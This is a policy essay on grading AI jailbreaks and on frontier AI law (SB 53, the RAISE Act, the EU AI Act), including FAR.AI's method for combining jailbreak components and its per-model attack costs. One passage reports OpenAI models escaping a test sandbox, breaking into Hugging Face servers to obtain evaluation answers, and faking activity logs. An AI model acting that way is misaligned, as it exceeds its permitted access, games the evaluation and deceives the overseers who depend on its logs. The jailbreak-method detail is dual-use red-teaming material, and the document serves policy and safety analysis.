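Anthropic illustrates the first axis, capability gain, with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021 and set off a worldwide rush to repair systems. Suppose that a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month and that no other tool could have. The capability gain would have been high, because the jailbreak would have given its user a way into a huge number of servers. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero and the jailbreak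 is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

This is a sensible way to measure harm, and it quantifies the argument from the data breach cases that the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. But it has the uncomfortable consequence that a company's jailbreaks become less severe when its competitors' safeguards get worse, because a rival's badly protected model counts as an available tool. If every developer let its models write a certain kind of attack code, none of their jailbreaks for that code would score above zero. Judge Hand refused to let the tugboat industry set its own standard of care in this way.

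The rule about stopping at zero can also underrate a jailbreak. A tester may try a new technique on something easy, as Amazon's researchers perhaps did, and the score then reflects that request even if the same technique would have unlocked something much worse. A grader can raise the level, but only after suspecting this. A better procedure would require the grader to try the jailbreak on a few hard problems before giving it a zero.

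On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored CJS-0, since every model tested could produce the same results. Anthropic drafted the scale in June, and its first axis matches the argument the company was making that month, perhaps not by coincidence. Officials who believed that the jailbreak could lead to Mythos-level hacking would have scored it much higher. The scale wouldn't have settled that disagreement, but it would have made clear to both sides which experiment to run.

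The draft also includes little about what a company must do after scoring a jailbreak. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The lower levels have no comparable deadline. A regulator could make the scale much more useful in law by adding deadlines, perhaps a day for CJS-4 and a month for CJS-2.

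In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, proposed a rating system that also grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easily an attacker can use them (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have used for two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. A flaw's base CVSS score stays the same as the flaw ages, but a jailbreak's CJS level can fall as public tools improve. Somebody would therefore have to keep checking the level, and a court looking at an old jailbreak would need to know its level on the day the developer learned of the jailbreak.

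### Companies that grade themselves

Adopting a common scale leaves open the question of who does the scoring. Developers currently do it, often by rules they don't publish, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to join in. But a company that advertises how well its model withstands attack has an obvious reason to call a successful one minor. Moving the scale from Anthropic to the Frontier Model Forum helps with consistency but does less about this conflict of interest, because the Forum's members are the companies whose models would be scored.

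Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a researcher who disagrees with a grade should be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the case in published statistics. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and the government at once, and give developers a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher can publish. The software industry has had something similar since 1988, when a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University began handling reports of security flaws. Gleave's organization tests models for developers, so he has ties to the industry, but the proposal would reduce his clients' influence.

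Researchers who find a jailbreak often can't get it graded at all. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, both companies required researchers to apply to a program and sign agreements that could keep them silent even after a fix. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model had given detailed guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Amazon's chief executive, by contrast, reached the Treasury secretary the same day.

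The Fable affair improved one of these routes. Anthropic now lets anyone report a hacking-related jailbreak of Fable without signing a secrecy agreement. It doesn't pay for the reports, but researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic. Its program for weapons-related jailbreaks was still closed in August. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the size of the risk. It is hard to think of another explanation, since a recipe for a pathogen is at least as dangerous as a software exploit.

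Developers can also learn of jailbreaks from each other. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which the Forum's member companies exchange information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses. The agreement could help developers fix several models at once, though outsiders can't easily tell how much the members use it.

Liability law may discourage developers from answering jailbreak reports. A reply creates a record that the developer knew about the flaw, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry that companies may avoid replying for fear that a future plaintiff will use that record against them. Music publishers used Anthropic's own guardrails against it in roughly this way. Excusing companies from liability for reported jailbreaks would remove that fear, but also much of the reason to fix the flaws. A court could instead treat a developer as knowing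 about a reported flaw whether or not it replied, so that it gained nothing by ignoring the report, and count a prompt repair in its favor.

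## Frontier AI laws and a proposed minimum standard for safeguards

California's SB 53, which covers the most capable AI models, had been in force for five months when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, but it provided no way to judge whether Fable's filters were good enough. SB 53 and a similar New York law require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but leave the plan's quality almost entirely to the developer. EU law requires good safeguards, but in general terms that specify no failure rate. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI published a test that could make those terms more precise, along with a proposed minimum standard.

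### The duty that California's governor vetoed

California's legislature first tried to impose a duty of care on AI developers. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required them to "take reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm. This standard, which comes from negligence law, would have let courts weigh a developer's precautions. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

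Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He was objecting to which models the bill covered, not to the duty of care. The objection is odd in hindsight because the law he signed a year later also covers only very large models.

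### SB 53 and the developer's own plan

The main duties in SB 53 fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe, among other things, how the company approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model.

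The law requires a company to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards, but it doesn't define an adequate safeguard. If the review finds the safeguards inadequate, the law forbids a release only if the company's own plan does.

Suppose one developer promises in its plan that expert testers will need at least 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and a tester finds one in 150. A second developer promises only to "apply mitigations appropriate to the risk", and a tester breaks its model in ten minutes. The first developer may have violated SB 53, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). The second has a much better defense, although its safeguards are far worse. Developers' lawyers therefore have good reason to keep plans vague.

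A separate rule bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Like the FTC's deception case against Tapplock, this rule does little to constrain a company that makes few promises.

The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out many jailbreaks. It covers only risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon can qualify. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so an attack in which a criminal directs a jailbroken model probably falls outside the definition.

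SB 53 is stricter in one respect than Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks. It excludes information that anyone can find in a similar form, but only "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer, though that argument is allowed under Anthropic's scale.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California, but a jailbreak counts as one only if it leads to serious harm. Even if the law had been in force, xAI would not have had to report the universal jailbreak that a researcher disclosed to the company in 2025.

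Supporters of this approach say that legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policies while the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

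That is a reasonable argument for the first few years, but it depends on somebody checking what the companies publish. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### The first year of enforcement

The law's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the evaluation they were taking. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters itself to measure how well they could hack, so the incident did not involve a jailbreak.

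State officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the hack. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers at a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold". KQED explains that the law covers incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The second reason is debatable. The exclusion applies to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. However, the state would also have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

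California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on November 16. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

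California Attorney General Bonta does not seem to have sought a penalty under SB 53 itself. His office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of building models without the safeguards and monitoring "necessary to adequately protect the public". SB 53 would not have let him challenge the quality of OpenAI's safeguards directly. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. If the order simply repeats the word "adequately", OpenAI can raise the vagueness objection that succeeded in the LabMD case.

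### New York's version

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so a court could have judged the safeguards themselves. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, which they did in March 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so New York cannot enforce it yet.

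The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops that prohibition and follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that lawmakers also removed a requirement for outside audits. The attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so the standard that applies is the developer's own.

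New York's law improves on California's in one respect, by requiring a plan to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. This makes the vague plan in the earlier example riskier. The law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer it, with the power to make rules. The office might use that power to specify how much detail is enough, for instance by requiring developers to name the jailbreak tests they run.

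The RAISE Act does not let private parties sue over violations, but it leaves other duties and remedies in place. An injured person could still bring a negligence claim and use the developer's published plan as evidence. A developer that ignored its plan would have trouble arguing that it had been careful. One that followed a weak plan would have complied with the Act but might still lose the negligence case.

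Both states' legislatures wrote in their laws' introductory findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". Findings explain why a legislature acted but don't create a duty, so neither state's attorney general can enforce those words.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act contains two relevant provisions. One is Article 15, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who can borrow money. These systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and resist attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses and change how the systems behave. A system breaks this rule if outsiders can manipulate it too easily, whatever its maker has published. But a general chatbot isn't usually high-risk, and the Digital Omnibus, which also banned nudification apps, postponed the high-risk rules until December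 2027 at the earliest.

Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots. Their developers must carry out adversarial testing, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Act's preamble lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the dangers this protection should take into account, so the cybersecurity requirement arguably covers jailbreaks as well as model theft.

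The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Signing it is voluntary. Developers that sign can rely on it to show that they comply, while others must find another adequate way to do so. Its safety and security chapter requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking as an example. None of the American laws comes as close to setting a standard for jailbreaks.

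Even so, the Code doesn't define "sufficiently". Each developer writes its own criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and may release the model only if it meets them. Unlike California, the European Commission can disagree with the developer's decision. It can test a model itself, order the developer to reduce the risk, and have the model withdrawn from the European market.

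The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2, 2026, and it does not seem to have fined any developer under Article 55 yet.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations above which a model is covered | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
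| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Can an official judge the safeguard's quality? | No, only the disclosures and whether the developer followed its plan | No, as in California | Yes |

For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's penalty for one violation. A fine that large would be hard to justify without an agreed way to measure "sufficiently robust".

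### FAR.AI's test

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, offer one way to measure it. They tested the leading models from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5), OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol), Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and xAI (Grok 4.5). They used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

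The team collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. It chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. Running all 1,500 on every request would have cost too much, so the team eliminated the weak ones in stages. A jailbreak had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others, before the team tried it on all 72.

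FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of a domain's harmful requests. An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed that it complied with the request, was relevant, and contained enough of the harmful information.

Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and 18 were universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's 500 combinations, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. None of the 1,500 was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

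*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that an attacker with the same software would spend, on average, about $58 to find one universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search, and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Searching only for a cyberattack jailbreak of Grok would cost $24.

For the other two models, FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak of this kind, if one exists. Researchers can set a lower limit without finding a jailbreak. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate is very probably below 0.3%, because a rate of 0.3% would produce 1,000 failures in a row only about 5% of the time. An attacker would then need more than 300 attempts on average, and researchers can estimate the cost of those attempts.

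The graders probably made the safeguards look somewhat better than they were. When people checked 600 of the answers, the graders had missed about 24% of the real successes and counted only about 2% of the failures as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69% and not counted as universal. These errors are too small to explain the gap between the companies, but they mean that "none found" does not rule out a universal jailbreak.

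All four companies had published safety plans before the test, yet the cost of breaking their models differed more than a hundredfold. A law that only requires companies to publish and follow their plans may do little to close that gap. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code, and it would struggle to argue that a model anyone with the right software could break for $58 was "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure".

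The companies have since released newer models, and FAR.AI does not seem to have published costs for them. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), by F5, which sells security products, describes a separate August test in which Claude Fable 5 also ranked first and Grok 4.5 last. But Grok 4.7 High ranked third in F5's later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. F5 uses its own tests, so this doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would do well in FAR.AI's, but it is a good reason not to judge the newer model by the July result.

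### A floor built from other companies' defenses

Along with the results, FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, a developer should have "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" that prevent the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's collection, alone or combined, from reliably producing usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. The standard still uses the word "reasonable", but it adds a list of attacks and a way to run them.

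Timm and colleagues say that developers can meet the standard with publicly described defenses that several competitors already use. These include monitors that read the model's reasoning, monitors that examine its internal activity, and separate filters for requests and answers. A model that fails the standard has a weakness that known methods could have prevented, but meeting the standard doesn't show that a model is secure.

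This makes the standard more useful for proving carelessness than for disproving it. In a negligence case, a failed test would show that the safeguards had a known kind of weakness, and competitors' safeguards would show that a remedy was available and affordable, at least for large companies. A developer that passed could use the result as evidence of care, but not as a complete defense, because reasonable care can require a precaution that a whole industry neglects.

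A judge could also use the standard to write a clearer order, such as "pass version 1.0 within 60 days" instead of "maintain adequate safeguards". The judge would have to specify who runs the test and how many combinations they try, because the building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, and a model might pass with one sample and fail with the next.

The European Commission could treat a model's failure to meet the standard as a reason to investigate under Article 55. FAR.AI itself suggests that governments require the standard for the AI they buy and use the results to decide which models to test more closely. In California, the standard would bind a developer that promised in its plan to meet it. Developers whose models already pass might well make that promise, but developers with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to make it.

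### What the test leaves out

FAR.AI's software uses attacks prepared in advance and doesn't adjust them to a model's responses, as a skilled person would. Timm and colleagues left out these adaptive attacks because they cost more, although they often work better against strong safeguards. A model that passes has therefore resisted known methods from one toolkit, which is easier than resisting a determined expert.

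The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so someone starting from nothing would need more money or time. A price of $14,000 might put off a teenager, but it wouldn't stop a government or a well-funded terrorist group. The figure is a lower limit, so the real cost could be far higher, but regulators can't tell from the test how much higher.

A bigger gap, at least for legal purposes, is that the test contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The American rules for medicine bottles and the Chinese standard for chatbots both test whether legitimate users can get what they need. A regulator that adopted the Minimal Standard would need a similar check.

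The definition of "universal" has a drawback too. It excludes a jailbreak that works on 70% of requests about biological weapons, although such a jailbreak could help an attacker a great deal. FAR.AI set the threshold high partly so that a few badly written requests wouldn't change the result. A regulator more worried about missing a dangerous jailbreak could choose a lower threshold for the most dangerous domains.

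Finally, the minimum standard depends on what the industry does, because it is built from the defenses in use. If the leading developers weakened their safeguards to save money, the standard would gradually weaken too. If they improved them, an unchanged model that passed in July could fail a later version. FAR.AI intends to update the standard, which is sensible for a research tool. A court judging a past injury should use the version that existed when the developer made its decisions, while a regulator could announce each new version in advance to give companies time to adapt.

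### Mandatory testing before release

In late 2026, two of the companies that would have to comply called for much stronger laws. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the leading companies, and government power to block risky training. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) says governments should be required to test the most advanced models before release and should set the "safety and robustness standards" themselves.

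Either plan would deal with the main weakness of SB 53, because someone other than the developer would check the safeguards. A statute that named the test, the pass mark and the time allowed for repairs could also help prevent another dispute like the one over Fable, because officials would find it harder to treat companies differently.

President Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The concern is that compulsory testing would protect the largest developers from competition. If preparing for a government test cost $5 million, that would be 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 5% for one that takes in $100 million. A two-month wait is also harder on a company with a single product and little cash. Microsoft wants governments to build on "standards and practices already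 emerging across industry", and those practices come mostly from the big companies.

A revenue threshold like the $500 million in SB 53 would remove most of that burden, but it would exempt a small company with a very dangerous model. It would be better to decide which models need testing based on their capabilities, and to have the government pay for testing smaller companies' models. FAR.AI's results suggest that a minimum standard would inconvenience large companies too, since the two models that failed came from Google and xAI.

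The objection is harder to answer for open-weight models. Their developers can't make everyone who downloads a model run a filter with it, so a robustness standard designed for hosted services could effectively ban publishing the weights of any powerful model. That would help companies that sell access to hosted models, such as Anthropic and Microsoft. A government might decide that some models are too dangerous to release with open weights, but it should do so openly, with evidence of what the models can do, rather than through a filter test that open-weight models can't pass.
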